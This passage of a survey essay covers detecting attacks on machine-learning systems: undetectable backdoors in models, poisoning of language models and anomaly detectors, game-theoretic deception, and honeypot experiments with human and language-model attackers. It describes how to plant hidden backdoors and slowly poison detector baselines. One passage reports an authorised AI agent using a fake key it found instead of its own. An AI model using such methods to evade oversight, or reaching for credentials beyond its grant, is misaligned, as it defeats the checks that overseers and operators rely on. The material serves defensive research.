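If a defender sets the threshold to flag 1% of the training data, and attacks make up 5% of that data, no detector can catch more than 20% of attacks of the same kind. If attacks make up 20%, the limit is 5%. This limit applies to any detector whose threshold is set this way, unlike the cap on how far an attacker can move a centroid. The defender can avoid it by setting the threshold on a trusted reference, meaning data they have reason to think the adversary couldn't influence.

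### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

An anomaly detector usually has to learn from normal data, without examples of attacks. Suppose 95% of honest logins happen during the day and 5% at night. Flagging night logins works well if intruders come at night and is useless if they come during the day. The training data is the same in both cases, so the detector's owner cannot determine from any amount of it whether the rule will work.

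Fang and colleagues studied the question formally in 2022, as out-of-distribution detection. Roughly, they count it as learnable if, as the training data grows, the learner's error approaches the lowest that any rule in its class can achieve, whatever the normal and unfamiliar data turn out to be. Learning can be hard even when normal and unfamiliar events never overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, for a finite set of possible events, the learner succeeds in every such case only if its class contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything.

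The centroid detector shows why a smaller class of rules fails. If normal data forms a ring, any ball that contains the ring also contains the hole in the middle, so the detector misses unfamiliar events there. A learner with access to every rule can avoid this by flagging whatever it hasn't seen before, but it then raises a false alarm at every new kind of honest event until it has seen nearly all of them. With just thirty yes-or-no measurements, there are about a billion possible events.

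This result is about guaranteed success in every case, but real defenders face only some cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that such detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This helps less when an adversary picks the case, because the defender may not know how much data is enough. A defender is better off if they can rule out some kinds of attack in advance. The plant's engineers, for instance, know that damage requires a high temperature, a fact about attacks that they couldn't learn from normal data.

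### Detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

One kind of unfamiliar input is the adversarial example, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Building classifiers that resist these changes has proved hard, so many researchers have tried to detect the altered inputs and reject them instead. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detection is not much easier, at least if computing time is unlimited.

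Suppose a classifier comes with a detector that is robust up to a distance ε. It accepts the original inputs, and if an attacker changes one by up to ε, the detector either rejects the result or the classifier still labels it correctly. From this pair one can build a classifier that rejects nothing and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Take an input z, which an attacker may have made by moving an original x by at most ε/2.
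2. Search everything within ε/2 of z for an input that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because x is in that region.
3. Give z the label of the accepted input. That input is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so it is within ε of x and its label must be correct.

The second step, searching every nearby image, would take far too long for an image with thousands of pixels, so the new classifier is useless in practice. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. If a good detector exists, the data must therefore contain enough information to train a robust classifier, and the only remaining obstacle is computing time.

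Tramèr used the reduction to check published results. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported performance implied an inefficient classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. This doesn't disprove the reports, but it makes them hard to believe, especially since *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already shown how to bypass ten detectors.

The reduction ignores computing time, so fast detectors could still exist where fast robust classifiers don't. It also covers only changes up to the chosen distance. If an attack has to alter an input much more than that to do harm, the defender may be able to detect it without solving the harder problem.

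### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Limits on the defender's computing time can also protect the attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it slightly. The bank can test the model on as many ordinary applications as it likes, but it will almost never try one that triggers the backdoor.

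The first construction uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision. Someone without the secret key can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, and seeing other people's triggering applications doesn't help them make a new one. But a bank that reads the model's code may notice the checker, since this construction doesn't hide it.

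The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the model's weights and its training data. It works for a simple network that decides by the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a bell curve and then learns the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer first picks a secret vector k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and flips its sign, which reverses the decision. The malicious trainer tampers only with the random numbers and can otherwise follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data.

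This attacker is protected because no known efficient method can tell these vectors from honest ones. The total variation distance offers no protection, since a defender with unlimited computing power could in principle find k. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone who could quickly distinguish the vectors could also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, and hence find short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have tried for decades to find short lattice vectors efficiently and failed.

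Undetectable backdoors also limit what testing can establish about robustness. Suppose someone invented a training method whose models had no adversarial examples. If the method could be undetectably backdoored, the backdoored version could produce a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish that model from a robust one.

The attacker here needs more access than most of the attackers discussed so far, because they train the model or at least control its random numbers. An attacker who can only poison the data may not get the same protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn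 to recognise them too. In Kaneko's tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the triggers that the attacker could install. When the secret was too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's model couldn't learn it either.

The defender still has to get those labelled examples, which may be difficult if the attacker rarely uses the backdoor. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised with the secret key in mind.

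Using a backdoor can also reveal it. In the cosine network, anyone who sees an application both before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get k. The bank may notice that a group of approved borrowers never repays.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can guard against a backdoor without detecting it, for example by supplying the random numbers for training and requiring the trainer to prove that they ran the agreed algorithm. This suits a client who is only buying computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the trainer also provides the expertise and chooses the method. Further training by the client may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that it behaves identically but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, never changes it.

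They also analyse smoothing, in which the client adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the original and altered inputs get almost the same answer, however maliciously the model was built. The averaged model stays accurate only if the correct answers vary smoothly, and adding more noise makes it less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the client will add can design a backdoor triggered by larger changes.

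Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, rely on known structure in the correct answers. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function f, so f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). To evaluate a suspicious input x, the client picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. With a suitable choice of r, each question on its own looks completely random, so an attacker who chose x has no influence over either. If the model is right on 99% of random inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the procedure with new values of r makes an error very unlikely.

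The client needs no access to the model's weights and never learns whether there was a backdoor, but must know something about the true rule the model is supposed to have learned. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for which loans will default or which programs are malicious, so it is unclear how far the method extends beyond problems with a neat mathematical structure.

### The hardness assumptions after the results of late 2026

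The total variation bound and the limit α/v hold even for a detector with unlimited computing power, so faster algorithms can't weaken them. The backdoor proofs, however, assume that certain problems are computationally hard, and several results in late 2026 cast doubt on such assumptions.

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes time of about 2^(n log log n / √log n), leaving out constants. That is less than exponential but still enormous, and the result doesn't give subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The signature backdoor needs only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but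 which no polynomial-time method can invert. The refutation doesn't come close to ruling out such functions, though nobody has proved that they exist.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. An attacker can build the signature backdoor from essentially any secure signature scheme, so new backdoors would still be possible if some schemes were broken. However, anyone able to forge signatures in a broken scheme could trigger existing backdoors that use it.

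The results closest to the cosine network's backdoor concern lattices. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal version of its Claude model, for problems on certain structured lattices. The extra algebraic regularity of these lattices makes encryption more efficient. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, reports that the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), much more slowly than anyone had thought possible. Even so, breaking the smallest of the current standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the advantage appears only when the structured parts are far larger than those in the standards.

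The backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which lack this structure. Anthropic found no faster attack on them with either a quantum or an ordinary computer, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security. The panel also mentions slightly subexponential attacks that use the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, but these too apply to structured lattices. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) still bases new proofs on the assumption that ordinary learning with errors, a close relative of the backdoor's problem, has no subexponential algorithm. The backdoor needs only the much weaker assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

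The assumption behind the cosine network's backdoor therefore remains unrefuted but unproved. *Beyond LWE* (2026) examines the consequences of a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would also break lattice problems. Researchers had refuted one proposed algorithm, but the survey points out that a failed attack doesn't prove a problem is hard. The lattice results don't support another version of the backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues built for networks of the more common ReLU units, because its security depends on the difficulty of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

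## Game models of deceivers and detectors

A detection rate measures how well a detector catches attacks in their current form, but attackers can change their methods. If an intruder with stolen passwords learns that a company flags night logins and switches to daytime, the company misses the intrusion and still gets the false alarms. To predict what a detector will catch after attackers adapt, the defender has to ask what they want and what they would lose by changing their behavior. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, starts from those questions.

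### Inspection and commitment

Suppose a driver can steal $100 of fuel from each load they bring to a depot. If the depot inspects the load, it recovers the fuel and the driver loses $900 in fines. Each inspection costs the depot $20. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

If the two sides choose without knowing each other's choice, neither can do the same thing every time. If the depot never inspected, the driver would always steal, and the depot would then do better to inspect every load. In the stable outcome, both act at random. The depot inspects 10% of loads, which makes stealing worth nothing on average (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $900 = 0). The driver steals from 20%, which makes an inspection worth exactly its cost (0.2 × $100 = $20). This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

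If the depot instead announces that it will inspect 11% of loads, and the driver believes it, stealing loses the driver $10 on average, so the driver stops. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. The depot's average cost falls from $20 a load to $2.20. Its chance of catching any given theft rises only from 10% to 11%, but theft falls from a fifth of loads to none. The difficulty is that the depot has to keep paying for inspections that never find anything.

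Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, note that security models often make the defender the leader because they assume attackers will observe the defence and react. Adversarial training rests on a similar game, in which the defender minimises the worst loss an attacker can cause.

The depot picks loads at random because a driver who knew which ones were safe would steal from those. Randomising a detector can likewise catch an attacker who plans around a known threshold, though it doesn't help against a fixed pattern of attacks. Suppose the chemical plant secretly draws a new alarm threshold uniformly between 2 and 6 degrees each week instead of always using 4. Each of the intruder's 3-degree steps then has a one-in-four chance of tripping the alarm, and all six go unnoticed only about 18% of the time.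 An intruder who never moves more than 2 degrees a week will still get through.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) formally justifies randomised detection in games where one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) applies the idea to honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate user has reason to touch. A defender with only a few honeypots places them at random, using probabilities from a Nash equilibrium, so that the attacker can't count on any route being safe.

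### From spam filters to strategic classification

Dalvi and colleagues brought this reasoning to machine learning in 2004 under the name adversarial classification. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes their model in three steps. First, the defender trains the best classifier for unaltered data. Next, the attacker, who knows this classifier, finds the change that gets each item past it with the least effort. The defender then assumes the attacker will do this and chooses the best response to each item, given that the attacker may have disguised it.

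The model does not cover how a spammer could respond to the new filter. It also requires the defender to know the attacker's costs and gains, which *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* calls unrealistic in security.

Brückner and Scheffer looked for equilibria instead of a single exchange of moves. In their 2009 model, both sides move at once, while in their 2011 model, the learner is a Stackelberg leader. According to *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), they argued that models in which the attacker's only aim is to hurt the defender are often too pessimistic. A spammer, for instance, wants sales and gains nothing from a filter's mistakes as such. Other researchers extended their work to attacks on training data and to randomised classifiers.

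*Strategic Classification* (2015) moves further from pure conflict by modelling people who adjust their data to get a favourable decision. Its example is college admission, where the college and a good student both gain if the student gets in. Suppose a marketplace wants to admit only sellers whose true reliability is at least 60 out of 100, and any seller can cheaply add up to 10 points by buying reviews. A cut-off of 60 admits sellers whose true score is as low as 50. Raising the cut-off to 70 corrects this, but sellers with true scores between 60 and 70 then have to buy reviews to get in. A defender who tightens a threshold to allow for deception may likewise burden honest people near it.

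### The price of distorting the data

*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) calculates how much performance a detector loses when distortion is penalized. It starts from the Neyman-Pearson test, which achieves the highest possible detection rate for a given limit on the false-alarm rate. The test flags a message m when f₁(m)/f₀(m) exceeds a cut-off, where f₁(m) and f₀(m) are the probabilities of m for abnormal and normal users.

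An attacker sits between the users and the detector, knows which users are abnormal, and can alter their messages. The attacker's penalty for certain detection is 1. The penalty for distortion is λ times the relative entropy between the altered and original messages, so a low λ means disguise is lightly penalized.

Changing the proportions of messages within the flagged region would cost something and gain nothing, and the same is true of the unflagged region. The attacker therefore has only one number to choose, the share q of abnormal messages that end up flagged. If that share was P before the distortion, the attacker minimises

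q + λ [q ln(q/P) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − P))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = e^(−1/λ) × P/(1 − P)

The attacker scales the density of every detectable message by e^(−1/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. This divides the odds of detection by e^(1/λ). A detector that would catch 95% of undisguised attacks starts with odds of 19 to 1. At λ = 1, the odds fall to about 7 to 1, a detection rate of 87%.

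| Price of distortion (λ) | Odds of detection divided by | A 95% detector now catches | A 99.9% detector now catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 87% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 72% | 99.3% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 11% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.1% | 4% |

The two detectors perform almost equally well in a test without an attacker, but at λ = 0.2 one catches eight times as many attacks as the other, and at λ = 0.1 both are nearly useless. The false-alarm rate stays the same throughout because the attacker doesn't alter normal users' messages, so monitoring that rate wouldn't reveal these failures.

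### A detector that expects distortion

The detector in that calculation is passive. It applies a test designed for undistorted data to distorted data, and the attacker, who moves first, exploits this. Hu and colleagues also use a signaling game to analyse a proactive detector, which knows that an attacker may have altered what it receives. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes the order of play in a signaling game. Chance first settles a fact that only the sender learns, then the sender chooses a message, and the receiver acts on it. In Hu and colleagues' game, the fact is whether the user is abnormal, the attacker is the sender and the detector is the receiver.

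The proactive detector calculates the probability that each message, as it appears after the distortion, came from a normal user, and flags the message if that probability is low enough. This limits the attacker, since moving too many attacks into a previously safe region would make that region suspicious.

In equilibrium, messages fall into three groups. The detector accepts those that are typical of normal users and flags those that are overwhelmingly typical of abnormal users. For the messages in between, the attacker blends the two distributions until each message lies exactly on the border between being accepted and being flagged. This band widens as the penalty on distortion, λ, falls. The ratio f₁/f₀ is 2.7 times as high at the top of the band as at the bottom when λ = 1, and 148 times as high when λ = 0.2.

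The proactive detector outperforms the passive one but still does worse than a detector that faces no attacker. Blending makes the two kinds of user harder to tell apart, and a detector that knows about the blending still can't recover the lost information. If distortion carries no penalty, the attacker can make the two kinds indistinguishable.

Attackers also benefit when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 messages in a million are attacks, and the defender wants every alarm to have at least an even chance of being real. The detector can then flag a message only if an attacker is at least about 100,000 times as likely to send it as a normal user is. An attacker who can distort messages freely can stay below that ratio without closely imitating normal behaviour.

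Hu and colleagues illustrated the theory with 25,193 connection records from a well-known 1999 dataset of traffic on a simulated air force network. They used a single yes-or-no feature, whether a login succeeded. About 71% of normal logins succeeded, compared with 3% of intruders' logins. With λ = 0.2, the proactive detector outperformed the passive one, and it outperformed a standard robust test over most of the range. Both detectors became almost perfect as users sent more messages. But the attacker in this study followed the model's equations, and nearly half the records were intrusions, so the study is a weak test of the model.

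### A receiver with a lie detector

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study deception that can leave detectable signs. In their main example, the deceiver is the defender of a network where each machine is either real or a honeypot. Real machines are normally busy and honeypots quiet, but the defender can run software that makes a honeypot look busy or a real machine look quiet. An intruder sees how busy a machine looks and also has an imperfect lie detector, such as a check for mouse movements that look automated. The intruder then attacks or withdraws, aiming to attack real machines and avoid honeypots. The defender wants the opposite.

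Full honesty is never an equilibrium. If the defender never disguised anything, the intruder would believe appearances and dismiss any alarm as an error. The defender could then disguise a honeypot and be certain to fool the intruder, however good the lie detector was. Lying every time is not an equilibrium either, because the intruder would read every appearance in reverse.

Whether the intruder should heed an alarm depends on how common honeypots are. Suppose the lie detector catches 90% of disguises but also raises an alarm at 30% of undisguised machines. Avoiding a honeypot is worth 22 points to the intruder, and attacking a real machine is worth 15. If 10 of 100 machines are honeypots and all 100 look busy, alarms go off at 9 honeypots and 27 real machines. Attacking all 36 gains 27 × 15 = 405 points, while avoiding them all gains 9 × 22 = 198, so the intruder should ignore the alarms.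 With 30 honeypots, alarms go off at 27 honeypots and 21 real machines, and the intruder should heed them. For these values, the lie detector affects the decision only when between 19% and 67% of machines are honeypots. Below that range the intruder should attack everything, and above it nothing.

Within that middle range, the defender has to mix truth and lies. A lie detector with a high detection rate leads to more honesty than an equally good one with a low false-alarm rate. To see why, suppose half the machines are honeypots and both kinds of mistake cost the intruder the same. The defender lies just often enough to make the weaker of the detector's two signals worthless:

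- With a 90% detection rate and 30% false alarms, an alarm is the weaker signal. The defender is honest about 300 machines in 400. These produce 90 alarms, and the 100 lies also produce 90, so an alarm tells the intruder nothing.
- With a 70% detection rate and 10% false alarms, silence is the weaker signal. The defender is honest about only 100 machines in 400. The detector stays silent for 90 of those and for 90 of the 300 lies.

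The defender's extra honesty doesn't help the intruder, who knows how often the defender lies and learns as much from a source that is wrong 75% of the time as from one that is right 75% of the time. The intruder misjudges 25% of the machines with either detector. A detector with rates of 80% and 20% would reduce that to 20%. In numerical experiments, Pawlick and colleagues also found that receivers did best when the two error rates were equal.

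More surprisingly, the deceiver sometimes does better when its opponent has a more accurate lie detector. When about 10% of machines are honeypots, an intruder with a poor detector ignores it and attacks every machine, while one with a good detector heeds its alarms and attacks less often. This helps the defender, who loses far more from an attack on a real machine than from an intruder avoiding a honeypot. Such a defender may do better to leave some clues to the deception in place. When 40% of machines are honeypots, though, the defender does best against the least accurate detector.

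### What the players have to know

All of these results depend on numbers that are hard to determine. Nobody can observe an attacker's λ directly, and a defender who estimates it at 0.5 when it is really 0.2 will expect to catch 72% of attacks but will catch only 11%. In the honeypot game, the intruder's best policy changes completely at a 19% share of honeypots, and the model assumes that both sides know the true share. Under the standard assumptions, as Zhang and colleagues state them, everything about the game is common knowledge except what the sender keeps private.

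Some results hold under weaker assumptions. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) models a defender who is unsure which type of attacker they face, and the defender's equilibrium strategy also minimises the worst loss that any attacker could cause. Pawlick and colleagues prove something similar for their signaling game, in which the receiver's equilibrium strategy earns the same average payoff whatever the sender does. The intruder who misjudges 25% of the machines would therefore do no worse against an irrational or badly informed defender, but would still need to know the lie detector's error rates.

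Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, considers the assumptions of full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs increasingly untenable for modern cyber conflict. A further problem for anomaly detection is that Hu and colleagues' model leaves out an attacker who shapes the baseline first and exploits it later, because the detector is given the distribution of normal messages at the start and never relearns it.

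### Professional attackers among decoys

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the largest experiment on how skilled people respond to such deception. The participants were professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to test their networks by attacking them. Each participant attacked an identical simulated company network of 50 machines, half running Windows and half Linux, with 130 user accounts. For some participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them failed. The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and measured heart rate, personality and reasoning ability. The exercise ran for two days, and the researchers changed the conditions on the second.

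On the first day, participants were in four groups, which differed in whether decoys were present and whether participants had read that "there may be deception on the network". *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed this day for 123 of the 139 participants. The table shows two measures of their progress. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and the researchers had left several machines vulnerable to it.

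| Group | People | Successful break-ins reported (average) | EternalBlue alerts from real machines (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys slowed the attackers. Of the typed commands that contained a machine's address, 52% contained a decoy's, about what random choice would produce when half the machines are decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any decoy, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. This warning is useful to a defender, although a single packet sent to a decoy was enough to trigger the alarm.

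Participants who were warned about the decoys aimed attacks from Metasploit, a standard toolkit, at twice as many decoys as the unwarned (3.4 against 1.7 on average). They also touched their first decoy after 12 minutes rather than 21, apparently because some went looking for the deception. A fully rational attacker can't lose by hearing the truth about decoys already in place, since they could always ignore it. On the other hand, only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, against 22 of the unwarned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress, but it could also mean that the warning made people sensibly careful.

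The unwarned group behaved somewhat like Pawlick and colleagues' intruder who thinks honeypots are rare and so disregards the evidence. Its members got 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages, against about 1,100 in each of the other groups, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the unwarned participants kept retrying because they blamed their tools or themselves.

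A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, though some people in that group blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist. The evidence that decoys reduced data theft is weaker than the summary of the results suggests. Thirteen participants without decoys took valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), but the later discussion calls it significant. The researchers also left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so readers can't tell how many measures showed no significant effect.

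The setting differed from a real intrusion in ways that could have affected the results. Participants had one day for work that more than half of them said usually takes a week or longer, and they faced no penalty for getting caught. The researchers expect more realistic decoys to work better. In *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment closer to the signaling game, with disguises for both the honeypots and the real machines.

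### Language models as players

Language models can now play the attacker, which makes such experiments much cheaper to repeat. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them, 10 for each of three ways of deploying them. In the trials with decoys, it aimed about 90% of its commands at the decoys. Because the attacker rarely succeeded even without decoys, the difference in success is weak evidence that decoys prevent theft. If decoys made no difference, both successes would still fall in the 10 trials without them about 6% of the time.

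These attackers also had no instructions about decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a language-model agent, unlike a fixed script, can reconsider a target when it finds signs of deception. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested the effect of instructions by running two versions of the same attacking system, one with a prompt explaining the known signs of honeypots and one without. Across three models and 1,544 attack reports, the version without the explanation identified 19% of the honeypots and the version with it identified 97%. Both versions mistook a real service for a honeypot less than 1% of the time.

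Both versions encountered the telltale signs about equally often, so the difference came from how the models interpreted them. The result resembles the signaling game, where the same alarm can be decisive or worthless depending on what the receiver already believes. However, the prompt supplied a rule for recognising honeypots as well as a suspicion, so a new kind of decoy without known signs might hold up better. Still, a defender who tests decoys only against attackers that have never heard of them will overestimate their value, just as a detector's owner does by testing only on undisguised attacks.

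*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of deception from that of ordinary security. A small language model attacked a mock database that leaked its access key through a debugging page. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi closed the leak, it failed in all 20. When the page served a fake key instead, the model also failed in all 20, and in 19 of them it used the fake key and lost its access. The deception prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it revealed the attacker.

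Decoys normally produce few false alarms because legitimate users have no reason to touch them. Legitimate AI agents may set them off more often. In one of Ghifiardi's later trials, an agent with the correct key and an authorised task found the fake key, used it instead of its own, and was locked out.

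## Experiments that corrupt what a detector learns as normal

Kloft and Laskov's bounds on how far an attacker can move a centroid detector's baseline don't cover the more complicated detectors that many organisations use. Researchers have tested how well those detectors withstand poisoning by corrupting their training data, retraining them and measuring what they miss.

### Slow poisoning on a backbone network

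Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, attacked a detector for a backbone network, which carries traffic over long distances between cities. They used six months of traffic records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. The records give the volume of traffic on each link every five minutes. The detector was meant to flag unusual surges between one hub and another, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle.

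The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. Traffic on many links rises and falls together over the day, so a few directions capture most of the normal variation, and four were enough for Abilene. The detector treats variation along those four directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much variation falls outside them. The filtering procedure for robust averages looks for bad data in the direction of greatest variance, but PCA treats that direction as normal. An attacker who can add data that makes traffic on one route vary enough can therefore get the detector to accept large swings there, including a later flood.

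An attacker can greatly increase the variance of a link's traffic without adding much traffic. Suppose a link carries 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the attacker adds 50 units in a randomly chosen fifth of the five-minute intervals. The average rises by only 10%, but the variance rises fivefold, from 100 to 500.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers who could add traffic but could not delay or delete anyone else's. The weakest knew nothing about the network and added traffic at random times. The second knew the current volume on one link and added the most when that link was already busy. The strongest knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add traffic to any of them. No real attacker has such powers, but testing this one showed how much damage was possible.

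On clean data, the detector missed about 4% of simulated floods. The attacker who knew one link's volume doubled that rate by adding 4% to the traffic along the target route, and raised it to 24% by adding 10%, as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. The all-knowing attacker reached 38% with the same 10%. That attacker needed to add about 30% to get 90% of floods through, which the network's operators would probably notice.

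These attackers did all their poisoning in the week before the flood. A "boiling frog" attack spreads the poisoning over several weeks. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's data, excluding anything that raised an alarm, so each week's poison only has to get past a detector that earlier poison has already shaped. By increasing the volume by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of getting a flood through after three weeks. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared several growth rates. At 5% or 15% a week, the detector began missing many more floods within a few weeks. At 1% or 2%, the attacker needed many weeks to get the same result but was harder to notice.

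The slow attack has only been shown to work on simulated weeks of traffic. Abilene's real traffic changed so much over the six months that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that the simulated weeks should have been easy for the detector, because honest behaviour in them never drifted, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. That seems right, but the result is weaker evidence that the attack would succeed on real traffic, where drift might also disrupt the attacker's careful schedule.

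### How ANTIDOTE resists extreme data

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values can't change much. It is the median distance of the readings from their median. For the readings 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 and 63, the median absolute deviation is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. If the last reading changes from 63 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 15.4, but the median absolute deviation is still 2.

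ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search for the directions in which this measure is largest, because no efficient exact method is known. It also bases its alarm threshold on medians and assumes, as the traffic data showed, that large deviations are more common than a bell curve would imply.

Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector. With 10% extra traffic on the target route, Nelson found that the original detector's trade-off between detection and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly. With moderate amounts of poison, the original detector approached random guessing. ANTIDOTE also protected nearly all of the network's 144 traffic flows. A simpler fix, keeping more than four directions in the original detector, had not helped.

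The comparison was fair to the original detector, because Rubinstein and colleagues used two weeks on which it had performed especially well. But it favored ANTIDOTE, because all three attackers chose their poison to exploit variance, which ANTIDOTE doesn't use. The results therefore show that ANTIDOTE withstands attacks designed for its predecessor. An attacker who knew that ANTIDOTE uses medians might do better.

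### When the poison itself must raise no alarm

Experiments on industrial plants have produced conflicting results on whether an attacker can poison a neural network. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) concluded in *Can't Boil This Frog* that poisoning one was very hard, but Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that it often worked.

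Both studies used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The attacker controls one sensor and might, for example, report that a full tank is nearly empty so that the plant keeps filling it until it overflows. The plant's controller and the detector both receive the false reading. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

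The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker therefore looks for poison P that makes the error on the planned attack as small as possible, subject to two limits:

error on P ≤ τ  and  error on normal data ≤ τ

where τ is the alarm threshold. Because of the limit on P, the attacker has to approach the attack in steps, each small enough for the current detector to accept. The limit on normal data rules out the result at the chemical plant, where the detector learned to accept 80 degrees but would have raised an alarm at 60. The attacker now has to widen the baseline without moving it away from normal behaviour. When the poison in these experiments did cause false alarms, the attacker's algorithm mixed in clean data until they stopped.

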